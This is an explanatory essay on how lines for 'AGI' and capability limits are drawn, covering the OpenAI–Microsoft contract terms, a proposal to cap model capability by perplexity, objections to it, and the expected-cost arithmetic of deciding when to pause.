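For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and Willison describes a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, and its phrase "most economically valuable work" is far too vague to settle who owns the rights to a technology.

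The companies tried to make the definition more exact. Willison cites a report from December 2024 that a later agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure, but it has little to do with intelligence. A narrow system could pass by selling extremely well, and a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away could fail unless somebody estimated what it might have earned. The test makes more sense as part of a contract, because it ensured that the investors were paid before their rights ran out.

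In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft, and Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030, when they would otherwise expire. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The published terms didn't include the standard the panel would apply.

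Under the current terms, which Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's own licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. A date is a much better line for this purpose, since the companies wanted to know how long the payments would last and nobody can dispute when 2030 ends. Brockman said five months after the announcement that AGI had probably arrived, but the payments to Microsoft didn't depend on whether he was right.

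### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a line for a different purpose. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In a follow-up, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed requiring new safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki suggests measuring capability by perplexity.

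Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next, then over *n* fragments:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a model gave the next three fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its loss is about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15, so its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

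The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies wouldn't cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

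This line has a clear purpose, which is to stop capability from outrunning safeguards, and it sets a numerical limit on perplexity. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December that perplexity leaves out too much. It describes a model after its first stage of training, on text, and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but Anthropic's index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. o1 became much more capable because of something that happened after the first stage, so a limit on perplexity would not have distinguished the two models.

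Kaplan also warned that companies held back in the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Limiting the size of car engines to prevent speeding would have a similar weakness, because manufacturers would find other ways to make cars faster. Perplexity could still be useful, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls it a good candidate for one such measure. A rule could combine it with tests of the finished model and require a company to stop if it reached either limit.

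Kaplan also objects that each company measures perplexity on its own code. A loss of 0.8 on one company's code might represent more ability than 0.7 on another's, if the second company's code is more repetitive. A shared set of secret test material would solve this, but someone independent would have to keep it. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas, according to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. The year before, OpenAI had accepted an independent panel on the question of how long it would keep paying Microsoft.

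### The costs of drawing it wrongly

Even with a good measure, someone has to decide where on it the line goes, and that depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability *p* that a new model is too capable for the available safeguards. If they stop the project and the model was safe, the cost is *F*, for a false alarm. If they let it continue and the model was dangerous, the cost is *M*, for a miss. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which works out as:

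*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluators should stop at any probability above 5%. They should stop only above 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The revenue share in the old Microsoft agreement was closer to the second case. A panel that wrongly verified AGI would have cost Microsoft as much in payments as a wrong refusal would have cost OpenAI. So if experts thought there was a 20% chance that a system had crossed some line, they could reasonably refuse to call it AGI for the contract and still recommend a pause for safety. Aguilera Briones similarly says that some false positives are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger protection early but not in one meant to settle disputes.

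The hard part is agreeing on *F* and *M*. A needless pause would delay whatever good the model might have done, and a company that paused alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". If companies agreed to pause together, each would lose less ground, which would lower *F* and justify stopping at a lower probability of danger.
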